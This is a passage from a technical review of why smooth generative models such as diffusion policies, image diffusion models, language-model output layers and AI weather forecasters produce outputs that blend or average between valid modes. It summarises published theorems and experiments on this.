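A larger L lowers the minimum without limit. The formula does not include training data, so adding correct demonstrations would not change the minimum for a given L. They could help only if they led the network to learn a steeper function.

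A policy can also lower the rate by rarely producing outputs from one mode. At W/L = 0.1, giving one of the two modes only about 1% of the outputs reduces the minimum rate from 8% to about 0.7%, because the transition between modes then happens at noise values that rarely occur. Dropping the mode altogether removes the need for a transition. Soh and Lim describe this as a tension between diversity and safety.

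They tested the theory on two-dimensional actions, with valid strips separated by forbidden gaps. They trained diffusion models and flow-matching models (which learn the velocities that carry noise to data) on valid actions only, then drew a million samples for each configuration. Hallucination rates rose roughly in proportion to the number of modes, and also rose with W divided by an estimate of L.

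Developers often keep L small because this makes training more stable. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) lists several ways to do so, including clipping a network's parameters and penalising steep gradients. But a small L can also limit how closely a model matches the true distribution. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved that, for models that turn Gaussian noise into data with a deterministic network, the distance between the generated and true distributions has a lower bound that depends on L and the separation of the modes.

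Salmona and colleagues also report that diffusion models did not have this limitation in their experiments. Soh and Lim's theorem covers diffusion models, but many gentle steps can combine into a steep function. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 can together stretch them by a factor of about 9,100. The theorem does not apply to the exact diffusion process for the answers 3 and −3, because its final answer jumps from −3 to 3 as the starting point crosses zero, so no finite L exists.

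The theorem therefore describes an approximation error, since it applies to models with limited steepness and an optimal estimator has no such limit. Liu, Hu and colleagues' theorem about hints also relied on a Lipschitz constant, but their constant limits how fast the output changes with the question, while this one limits how fast it changes with the noise.

### Choosing the mode first

A discrete choice removes the obstacle. Suppose a model first tosses a coin to choose between left and right, then uses continuous noise to fill in the details of the route. There is no gradual path from heads to tails, so the proof no longer applies, and each half of the model can be arbitrarily smooth. The number question needs only the coin, with heads giving 3 and tails giving −3.

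Soh and Lim mention several designs of this kind, including policies that sample discrete tokens and networks that choose between specialised subnetworks. They cite two such systems that performed better than earlier ones, but call this evidence only suggestive. A robot's high-level planner could also choose the mode before the continuous part of the policy starts, but the planner then has to avoid choosing a blocked route.

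Language models already make a discrete choice whenever they sample a token, so their answer can change from "New York" to "San Francisco" without first naming a city halfway between them.

### Many modes, narrow targets and long tasks

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, ask how many modes a smooth policy can cover. Behavioural cloning trains a robot to imitate demonstrations. They count a mode as represented if the policy gives it a probability above τ, and write Δ for the smallest distance between two modes. The number N of represented modes then satisfies

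N ≤ 1 + [2(√(2π)|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)τ)] × L/Δ.

For τ = 0.01, the bound is about 1 + 545 × L/Δ, so if L/Δ is 0.01, the policy can represent at most six modes. No more than 99 modes can each have a probability above 1% in any case, so the bound adds no information once L/Δ exceeds about 0.18.

Their experiments used four navigation tasks, in which a policy saw one image and produced a whole path of 60 steps. In the tasks with two and four modes, the estimated ratio L/Δ was 7.9 and 17.7, and 100% and 99% of the paths succeeded, respectively. In the two tasks with 16 modes each, the ratio was 2.63 and 1.67, and 47% and 41% succeeded. A measure of how much of the noise between modes led to invalid paths was negligible in the first two tasks and about half in the others.

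This pattern fits the theory, but the tasks with lower ratios also had more modes and were harder. All four ratios were far too high for the bound on N to explain the failures. The policy represented every mode in three tasks and 15 of 16 in the last, so its failures came from invalid paths between modes. Datres and colleagues also estimated the number of modes in standard simulated robot benchmarks and found an average between 1.0 and 1.23 per situation, so those tests may have few gaps to cross.

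Smoothness can cause errors even when there is only one mode, if that mode is very narrow. Soh and Lim give the example of grasping a mug from the side. They describe an action by seven numbers, but a good grasp can vary freely only in its height and its angle around the mug. Valid actions therefore lie within a small tolerance of a two-dimensional surface in seven-dimensional space. Halving the tolerance divides the volume of valid actions by about 2⁵ = 32, so the policy's probability density there must become about 32 times higher to keep the same success rate. The policy can do this by squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of actions or by sending many separate regions of noise to the same actions. Repeated refinement makes the squeezing easier, and the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

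Small error rates add up over a long task. A robot with an 8% chance of taking an invalid action at each step completes 20 steps without one only 19% of the time. With a 0.8% chance, it does so 85% of the time. Soh and Lim show that if a robot checks complete plans and starts over after each failure, the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. They recommend partial checks that rule out whole families of bad plans at once.

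### Samples between modes in diffusion models

Image models show the same kind of error. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from an equal mixture of three Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples they generated fell between neighbouring centres, where the training data had none. In the true distribution, only about two numbers in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from their own centre.

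Samples between modes became rarer when the researchers used more training data or more denoising steps. Samples between two modes also became rarer when the researchers moved one of the modes further away. In Soh and Lim's theorem, a wider gap raises the minimum rate when L is fixed. The two results need not conflict, because a model trained on more distant modes can learn a steeper function.

With 25 two-dimensional Gaussians in a square grid, the extra samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid to form a diamond, the lines of extra samples rotated with it.

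To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues compared the score function the network had learned with the true one, which they could calculate because they knew the mixture. The true score changes abruptly between modes when little noise is left, but the network had learned a smoother version. The difference was clearest in about the last 20 of the 1,000 denoising steps.

The answers 3 and −3 show why this is hard to learn. If they are equally common, the conditional mean 3 tanh(3x/σ²) has a slope of 9/σ² at x = 0. The slope is 9 at a noise level of σ = 1 and 900 at σ = 0.1, where the network has to approximate an almost vertical step. At σ = 0.1, zero is also 30 standard deviations from both answers, so noisy training values almost never fall near it. An error there therefore has almost no effect on the loss, even though it can leave a sample between the two answers.

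As a control, Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the exact one and kept the rest of the sampling process the same. They found no samples between modes.

This result contradicts the claim that optimal models hallucinate, at least for diffusion models. A diffusion model that reached the minimum of its squared-error loss under the true distribution would learn the exact score. If minimising that loss caused the blends, they should have remained when the exact score replaced the learned one. They disappeared, which fits the argument that exact denoising gives true samples, so the blends came from the network's failure to reach the minimum.

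The researchers could run this control only because they had constructed the distribution themselves. Nobody knows the exact score for photographs, so the evidence there is less direct. Aithal and colleagues trained one model on simple pictures with three columns, where the first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, which never happened in the training data. Another model, trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands, produced some hands with missing or extra fingers.

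A sharp picture of a six-fingered hand is not a pixel-by-pixel average of two training pictures. For the shapes, the researchers suggest that the blending happens in the network's internal representation instead. In a two-dimensional plot of that representation, pictures with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This supports the explanation, but such plots can distort distances, and no one could repeat the test with the exact score.

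A diffusion model predicts the clean image at every step, and the researchers also found that for hallucinated samples this prediction kept changing late in the process. By rejecting samples whose predictions varied a lot, they removed 95% of the hallucinations in the one-dimensional test and kept 98% of the good samples. For images of hands, they removed 80% of the hallucinations and kept 81% of the good samples.

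### Making the score steeper

In June 2026, Bhosale and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the smoothness of the learned score. They used three Gaussians centred at 1, 1.5 and 2. When they penalised large network weights more strongly, the score became smoother and more samples fell between the modes. Using a smaller training set had the same two effects. On photographs of hands, they could only estimate the error in the score, but this estimate was correlated with the hallucination rate (R² = 0.44).

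They also derive a lower bound on the density that a model gives to a point x outside the data:

p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sd − Ld²/2).

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest region of high density, C is the lowest density on the edge of that region, S limits the size of the score, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant. The score is the gradient of the log density, so bounding the score limits how fast the density can fall away from the data. If C = 0.1, S = 2, L = 4 and d = 1, the density is at least 0.0018. If L is 40 instead, the bound drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

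The bound shows that a smooth score must leave some density outside the data. A steeper score permits a lower density but does not guarantee one. The role of L depends on what S means. If S is the size of the score at the edge of the region, L limits how quickly the score can grow beyond it. If S limits the score everywhere, the simpler bound C exp(−Sd) already holds and L is unnecessary.

To reduce hallucinations, Bhosale and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises small derivatives of the score. Calculating all the derivatives would take too much computation for images, so the method estimates them from the variance that the network predicts at each denoising step. The penalty becomes stronger towards the end of denoising, when hallucinations tend to arise. The table shows hallucination rates for models that work on pixels and for latent models, which work on a compressed version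 of the image.

| Images | Pixel model | With the penalty | Latent model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The abstract gives the reduction as up to about 25%, which evidently means percentage points. For the pixel model of shapes, the rate fell by 26.5 points, about nine-tenths of its original value. The effect was much smaller in some other tests, such as a two-dimensional grid of Gaussians, where the rate fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%. The baseline rate for hands varied from 11.0% in one comparison to 23.3% in another, so the exact size of that improvement is uncertain.

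On the Gaussian mixtures, where the exact score is known, the penalty also brought the learned score closer to the exact one. Ordinary training had therefore stopped short of the optimum. Too strong a penalty increased hallucinations again.

Other researchers change the sampling process. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the second derivative of the score to find uncertain regions between modes and sharpen the score there. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) selects a class of image at each denoising step and steers the step towards it. Bhosale and colleagues compare the published results of dynamic guidance with their own on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Dynamic guidance had higher precision (0.75 compared with 0.68), meaning that more of its images resembled real ones, but lower recall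 (0.23 compared with 0.51), meaning that its images covered less of the variety of real ones. This looks like the trade-off between diversity and safety that Soh and Lim describe for robots.

### Smoothing as a source of new images

Removing all smoothing would create a different problem, because the model could then only reproduce its training images, as *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) explains. In practice, a diffusion model learns from a finite set of images, and the score that minimises its training loss is the exact score of that set. To make anything new, the network has to miss that minimum.

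Chen works through the simplest case, with training data at −1 and 1. At a low noise level σ, the exact score of the data is close to (1 − x)/σ² for positive x and (−1 − x)/σ² for negative x, so it jumps at zero. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a score that replaces this jump with a straight line between −(1 − κσ) and 1 − κσ, where a smaller κ means more smoothing.

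With κ = 2 and σ = 0.2, the line runs from −0.6 to 0.6. Denoising with the exact score would move a noisy value of 0.3 to 1, but the smoothed score moves it to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. About 2.3% of the noisy values fall in this range, and all of them end up strictly between the two training points.

The smoothed score adds only about 0.006 to the minimum training loss at very low noise levels, on a scale where a model that always predicts a score of zero has a loss of about 1. A model can therefore come very close to the minimum loss and still put more than 2% of its samples where there are no data.

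Whether those samples are hallucinations depends on what the data represent. A sample at 0.5 is valid if −1 and 1 are two positions of a moving hand, which could also be at 0.5, but wrong if they are the only two correct answers to a question. Chen shows that, in higher dimensions, smoothing can fill in the line between training points without spreading samples away from that line, which is a simple form of generalisation. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* likewise notes that blending modes isn't always a fault, since users can guide a model to combine features that never occurred together in its training data.

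The ideal score is therefore the score of the true distribution, which is smooth where valid images vary continuously and steep where they form separate groups. More training data brings the score of the training set closer to this ideal. A general preference for smooth or steep functions cannot do this, because it applies equally to gaps where valid images exist but are missing from the training set and to gaps where no valid images exist.

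### Output layers in language models

Language models output discrete tokens, so the argument about continuous noise doesn't apply to them directly. But their output layer can cause a similar problem. The network summarises the text so far in a list of D numbers, called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of D numbers, called its embedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the token's score. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

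The vocabulary is usually much larger than D, so the scores cannot all vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if D is too small for the variety of distributions in a language, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, whatever its parameters and however good the rest of the network is.

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, studied how this affects predictions when several different words could come next. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, and then makes a decision. The next word should be "king" or "woman", with a probability of about 40% each. GPT-2 gave 50% to "woman", 20% to "queen" and 10% to "man".

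*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) links this kind of error to the way the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram. In an exact parallelogram, the embeddings of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". The scores then have equal sums too, for any hidden state, so

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man).

If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, at least one of the other two words must be at least as likely as they are. Each correct word can then have a probability of at most 25%, so at least half of the sampled words are wrong. The model can avoid this by giving one correct word a high probability and the other a low one, much as a smooth robot policy can avoid the gap by dropping a mode. GPT-2's probabilities fit this pattern. In an exact parallelogram, "king" would get only 0.2 × 0.1/0.5 = 4%.

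Real embeddings form such shapes only approximately, and most groups of words don't have this problem. A model can give three words any relative probabilities if their embeddings don't lie on a straight line. This is consistent with Chang and McCallum's finding that the problem is serious among words whose embeddings lie in a small subspace.

This is again an approximation error. Cross-entropy would be lowest at the true distribution, but the output layer cannot express it. More data would not help as long as the embeddings keep this structure. A wider hidden state gives the embeddings more dimensions. Researchers have also designed other output layers, partly to make summaries more factual.

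How much this matters in current models is unclear. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the output layer as a partial limit on what models can express in practice. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that a hidden state of only two numbers can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. For example, if the token embeddings are points on a circle, a hidden state that points towards one of them gives that token the highest probability, and lengthening the hidden state raises this probability as close to 1 as desired. In principle, the limit therefore doesn't affect greedy decoding, and it matters mainly for sampling.

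*Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the output layer does more harm during training, because often only 1–5% of the size of the error signal gets through it to the rest of the network. Murugan (2026) disputes this in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*. Murugan's experiments restricted the backward signal without changing the model's predictions or the training of the output layer, and they did not establish that the normal loss of signal is harmful. The part of the signal that does not get through still trains the output layer.

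Even if the limit is common, it can explain only some hallucinations. It applies when several words are correct and the embeddings of other words lie between theirs. It doesn't explain a wrong answer about one person's birthday, because that question has a single correct answer and an output layer can easily put nearly all the probability on one date.

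## Averaged and sampled outputs in images, weather forecasts and robots

Liu, Hu and colleagues' theory predicts that trained systems will average between correct answers. The reply is that a model that samples need not do so. Both claims can be checked in image restoration, weather forecasting and robot control, where engineers have trained networks both to give a single best answer and to sample from a distribution. Their results also show the drawbacks of avoiding averages.

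### Accuracy and realism in restored images

Image restoration recovers a picture from a damaged version, which may be noisy, blurred or incomplete. Usually many originals could explain the same damaged picture. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, judge a restoration in two ways. Distortion is its average distance from the original. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, is how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of natural ones. If a judge sees one picture that is equally likely to be natural or restored, the best possible judge identifies it correctly with probability

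½ + ½ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pictures. With perfect realism, the judge can only guess. Realism alone is easy to achieve, since a program that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would be perfectly realistic.

Blau and Michaeli proved that low distortion and realism conflict for every measure of distortion. The best possible methods can reduce distortion further only by becoming less realistic. They also showed that no loss avoids this problem reliably. If a loss has a single best restoration method and that method is perfectly realistic, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of pictures can make it unrealistic. If several methods tie for the lowest loss, at least one of them is unrealistic. These theorems concern losses that compare one output with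 the original, so they do not cover proper losses on predicted distributions.

One of their experiments used 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images. They added noise and calculated two optimal restorations. The one with the lowest squared error was blurred. The most probable image was sharp, but it was blank more often as the noise increased. A blank image was 5,400 times as common as any particular image of a digit, so it was the best guess when the noise hid the original. The record of 100 heads shows the same conflict between probability and typicality.

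Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact cost of realism under squared error. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let X* be the conditional mean of the original given the damaged picture, D* its expected squared error, and P* the distance between the distribution of X* and that of the originals. The lowest error of any method whose outputs are within a distance P of the originals' distribution is

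D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))².

This holds because the method's output depends on the original only through the damaged picture, so its expected squared error is D* plus the mean squared distance between the output and X*. That mean squared distance is at least the square of the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the output and X*. By the triangle inequality, the Wasserstein distance is at least P* − P, so if P is below P*, the mean squared distance is at least (P* − P)². A weighted average of X* and the best perfectly realistic output attains this minimum.

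Suppose the original is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the damaged version contains no information about it. Then X* is always 0, and D* and P* are both 1.

| Output | Distance from the true distribution | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 at random | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 1 or −1 at random | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 or −1 at random | 0 | 2 |

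Answering 0 has the lowest error, but 0 is never a real value. A perfectly realistic answer has twice the error, because it is right half the time and off by 2 the other half. The second row also has the lowest possible error for its distance, although neither 0.5 nor −0.5 ever occurs. A method can therefore come closer to realism in this sense without producing any valid outputs. The third row has the same distance and a higher error, but three-quarters of its outputs are valid.

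Sampling from the conditional distribution always has an error of 2D*, but Freirich and colleagues show that another perfectly realistic method is often more accurate. Suppose the originals follow a standard Gaussian and the damaged version Y adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The conditional mean is Y/2, which has an error of 0.5 but only half the variance of the originals. Sampling restores the variance but raises the error to 1. Multiplying Y by 0.707 instead of 0.5 also restores the variance, with an error of only 0.586. This counts as perfectly realistic because realism here means only that the outputs as a whole have the same distribution as the originals. An individual output need not be typical of the originals that fit its input.

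### Invented detail that looks real

In imaging, "hallucination" often has the opposite meaning from the one in Liu, Hu and colleagues' theory. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses it for realistic details that the original does not contain. A blurred blend of several possible faces is a hallucination in the first sense, while a sharp face with the wrong eyes is one in the second, even though it would be a plausible photograph of someone else. In the example above, 0 is always a hallucination in the first sense. Choosing 1 or −1 at random avoids these, but half of the answers are hallucinations in the second sense.

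Cohen and colleagues analyse invented detail through the uncertainty of the error, which they measure by its entropy power,

N = e^(2h/d)/(2πe),

where h is the entropy of the error given the damaged picture and d is the number of dimensions. For a Gaussian error in one dimension, N is the variance. The inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the original itself, given the damaged picture.

They also use a stricter definition of realism, which requires the outputs for each input to have the same distribution as the originals that fit that input. With perfect realism, the error is the difference between two independent draws from one distribution. The entropy power of a sum or difference of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers, so the uncertainty is at least twice the inherent amount. In the Gaussian example it rises from 0.5 to 1. The lower-error method,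 0.707Y, is not realistic under this definition, because it gives only one output for each input.

For imperfect realism, Cohen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is at least η(P) times the inherent amount, with

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1).

Here P is the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of how much two distributions differ. At P = 0.1, the factor is 1.40 in one dimension and 1.91 in 100 dimensions. They conclude that the conflict is more severe in high dimensions. However, this divergence adds up over independent dimensions, so a total of 0.1 over 100 dimensions means a much closer match in each dimension than 0.1 in a single dimension. If the divergence per dimension is held fixed, the factor stays the same as the number of dimensions grows.

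Entropy power is also an imperfect measure of invention, because it measures how much the error varies and ignores any error that is the same every time. If a program produced one fixed restoration for each medical scan and then added the same non-existent spot to all of them, its entropy power would still be no higher than the inherent uncertainty.

Cohen and colleagues tested methods that enlarge photographs fourfold and diffusion models that fill in missing regions. No method combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the best methods, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty. They could not calculate the entropy for whole images, so they used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. The same covariance largely determines the squared error, which partly explains the strong relationship they found between uncertainty and distortion. The researchers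 did not count invented details directly.

*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) lets users choose between the two extremes after training. It uses a network that moves noisy images towards clean ones. Jumping straight to the end at the network's current velocity gives the conditional mean. The network also learns its average velocity over longer stretches of the path, and using a longer stretch gives a sharper result. In the Gaussian example, lengthening the stretch gradually raises the multiplier of Y from 0.5 to 0.707. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this follows the optimal curve exactly for Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction.

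They measured how much this changes actual restorations. They scored realism using FID, a distance between collections of real and restored images, so a lower score is better.

| Task | FID, most accurate setting | FID, most realistic setting | Approximate rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 90% of pixels missing | 48.9 | 46.8 | 34% |
| Faces, motion blur | 53.7 | 52.6 | 9% |
| Animals, 90% of pixels missing | 13.5 | 9.1 | 50% |
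| Animals, motion blur | 20.4 | 14.0 | 62% |

The rises are converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratios, and all are below the 100% rise that sampling would cause in theory. The control worked less smoothly when a large square of the image was missing. Even the most realistic setting did not always produce more realistic images than competing methods.

### Blurred weather forecasts

The clearest measurements of averaging in trained systems come from weather forecasting. Models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather, and most output a single future state. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small differences in today's weather grow, and the same measurements are compatible with many futures. The average of those futures keeps the features they share and smooths out the rest. The benchmark paper *WeatherBench 2* (2023)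 notes that this average is not a realistic state of the weather.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, work out how much detail should disappear. They split a weather map into waves of different lengths and define the energy at each length as the sum of the squared amplitudes. By the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome is the variance of its conditional mean plus the average variance that remains. For the optimal forecast under squared error, this gives

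true energy − forecast energy = unpredictable variance

at every wavelength. Small features become unpredictable first, so the blur should start there and spread to larger features as the forecast looks further ahead.

They tested this on ten AI models, starting forecasts from 30 dates across all seasons. One day ahead, nearly all the models had close to the right energy down to wavelengths of about 270 km. By day 5, the seven models they list as trained on squared error had lost more than half of the energy at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 they had lost more than half at about 1,300 km. These seven models have very different architectures, which suggests that the loss causes the blur. The other three, trained with losses on distributions, kept their fine detail.

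Squared error discourages detail because it penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast put it and once where it really was. If a wave of amplitude A is misplaced by a fraction f of its wavelength, the mean squared error is A²(1 − cos 2πf). Leaving the wave out costs A²/2. Omission is therefore better once the wave is misplaced by more than a sixth of its wavelength, or about 83 km for a 500 km wave. (Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, which does not follow from their formula.)

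In a more direct test, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) kept the same model, GraphCast, and fine-tuned it with a loss that separates errors in the strength of features from errors in their position. The model's effective resolution, the size of the smallest features it represents properly, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength also improved. The blur in the original forecasts therefore did not come from a lack of capacity in the network.

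The length of the forecasts used in training also affects how much a model blurs. GraphCast predicts six hours at a time and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Its developers trained versions over different numbers of steps, then blurred the finished forecasts by the amount that minimised the squared error. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that versions trained over more steps gained less from this extra blurring, because they had already learned to blur. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) describes a related effect in ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Training another model over longer periods made its forecasts differ less from one another, so the ensemble no longer reflected the real uncertainty.

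Short training steps do not remove the effect completely. AICON, an operational weather model trained on three-hour steps, produces forecasts with a higher effective resolution than those of other leading AI models. But according to *AICON* (2026), the model's medium-scale variability still falls during the first 24 hours, while that of the physics-based model ICON rises.

### How close the blur is to a true average

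Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, tested whether Pangu-Weather produces an average and compared its forecasts with the mean of an ensemble from a physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. After 12 to 24 hours, the ensemble mean still had nearly all its fine detail, but Pangu-Weather had lost much of it. After five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy than the ensemble mean in large weather systems. Its forecasts were therefore too smooth at first and not smooth enough later to be the true mean.

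Part of the early blur therefore cannot come from unpredictable weather. Bonavita says Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error, whereas Garg and colleagues list it under squared error. Absolute error favours the median rather than the mean, but the median also smooths out uncertain detail.

The missing detail can make a forecast understate a storm's strength. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a minimum pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri. The physics-based model predicted 957 hPa, and the actual minimum was 944 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so Pangu-Weather had forecast a shallow low-pressure system instead of a severe typhoon.

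Not every model trained on a single-output loss produces smoother forecasts. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lost fine-scale wind energy after five and ten days, but that FuXi had too much, possibly because of artificial noise. Garg and colleagues, however, include FuXi among the models that lose energy. *WeatherBench 2* also found that AI models tended to have too much fine-scale energy in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, although they lost it in other variables. Real networks make errors beyond the averaging that the theory predicts.

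### Forecasts that sample

Ensemble models can instead learn from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper loss on distributions. For an ensemble with members X and X′ drawn independently, and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term rewards members for being close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. If the outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability, an ensemble whose members are all 0 has an expected CRPS of 1. An ensemble split evenly between 1 and −1 scores 1 − ½ = ½, so predicting the two real outcomes gives a lower loss than predicting their average.

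Models usually apply this score to each location separately, so it does not measure whether the forecasts for different locations are plausible together. Suppose it will rain in exactly one of two towns, each with probability one half. An ensemble that sampled rain for each town independently would have the best possible score in both towns. But half of its members would show rain in both towns or in neither, just as filling in words independently produces "San York".

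*FourCastNet 3* (2025) raises this concern about its own training. Its developers examined a single ensemble member at 6 hours, 15 days and 60 days ahead and saw no blurring. One forecast cannot rule out subtler inconsistencies, but Garg and colleagues' measurements support the finding. They scored both FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, another model trained with a form of CRPS, above 0.94 on their index of spectral fidelity. FourCastNet 3's loss also includes a spectral term that evaluates patterns across the whole globe. Atlas, a diffusion model, kept its fine detail through day 15 but had too much of it, and the excess grew over time.

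As in image restoration, a single sampled forecast has twice the minimum expected squared error, so a model that produces blurred forecasts can score better while giving a less realistic picture of the weather. The trade-off of Blau and Michaeli applies to each single output, and an ensemble largely avoids it. Forecasters can use the ensemble's average when they want the smallest error and look at individual members to see what a storm might be like. If the M members are independent draws from the true distribution, their average has an expected squared error of only 1 + 1/M times the minimum, which is 2% above the minimum with 50 members.

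### Robots that go left or right

In robotics, the standard argument for generative models is that averaging a route to the left of an obstacle with one to the right produces a route into the obstacle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that people grasp by the handle or the rim, where the average of the two may not be a grasp at all. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) expresses the common view that ordinary imitation learning often reduces varied demonstrations to an average.

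Ordinary imitation here means a regression policy, which outputs one action for each observation and is trained to minimise squared error. Generative policies sample their actions, usually with diffusion or flow matching. They often have higher success rates than regression policies, and many researchers have attributed this to the generative policies' ability to represent several modes.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks. It used the same networks for both types of policy, because earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a better network. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision, such as inserting a part. The two types differed little on tasks known for having several modes, such as Push-T.

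In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. *PRISM* (2026) describes how the demonstrations mostly agree when the robot starts near a corner of the T, but split between left and right when it starts near the centre. Pan and colleagues placed the robot on the line of symmetry and sampled many actions from a flow-matching policy, and all of them went to the same side.

They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. Averaging should have ruined the policy's performance if it had been choosing between left and right.

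A third test removed multiple modes from the data. Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a trained policy that always gave the same action for the same observation. With the original human data, the flow policy had succeeded 78% of the time and the regression policy 58%. With the new data, the rates were 72% and 64%. The gap shrank by three-fifths, from 20 points to 8, though Pan and colleagues call the narrowing slight. The remaining gap was present even though there was only one action to learn for each observation. The narrowing may come partly from removing hidden modes in the human data and partly from removing ordinary human inconsistency.

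To find another explanation, Pan and colleagues built a policy that predicts an action and then refines it once. It learns the refinement step from noisy versions of the demonstrated actions, but it is deterministic when in use. It performed about as well as the flow policy. On the hardest of four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression. They conclude that refinement combined with noise during training matters more than learning a distribution.

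### A better loss for single actions

In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) propose a different reason for the gap. A residual is the difference between the predicted and the demonstrated action. Under squared error, the training signal grows in proportion to the residual, so a few large residuals can dominate training and leave the network less accurate elsewhere. They found that large residuals were much more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution.

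Their policy still predicts one action, but also predicts a scale σ for its likely error. With r² as the mean squared residual, its loss per coordinate of the action is

½ ln σ² + ((c + 1)/2) ln(1 + r²/(cσ²)).

The logarithm limits the influence of large residuals, and a smaller c limits it more. The table shows success rates on three simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark and network | Squared error | Generative policy | New loss |
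|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, U-Net | 81.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| RoboMimic, transformer | 82.6% | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| RoboCasa-GR1, fine-tuned GR00T | 35.6% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| SIMPLER Fractal, fine-tuned GR00T | 60.6% | 67.8% | 65.3% |

On a real robot, Zhou and colleagues found that the new loss also closed most of the gap on three tasks, including Push-T.

A calculation suggests that the new loss does not work by making the policy predict one mode instead of the average, although losses that discount large errors can have that effect. Suppose two actions are equally common for one observation, with every coordinate equal to 1 in the first and −1 in the second. At c = 4, the value that worked best in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the expected loss is 0.56 for the average and 0.84 for either action, using the best σ in each case. Since the average has the lower loss, the new loss's success on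 these benchmarks is further evidence that averaging was not the main problem there. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their policy cannot represent several modes and recommend it for tasks where these are limited.

### When several actions are really possible

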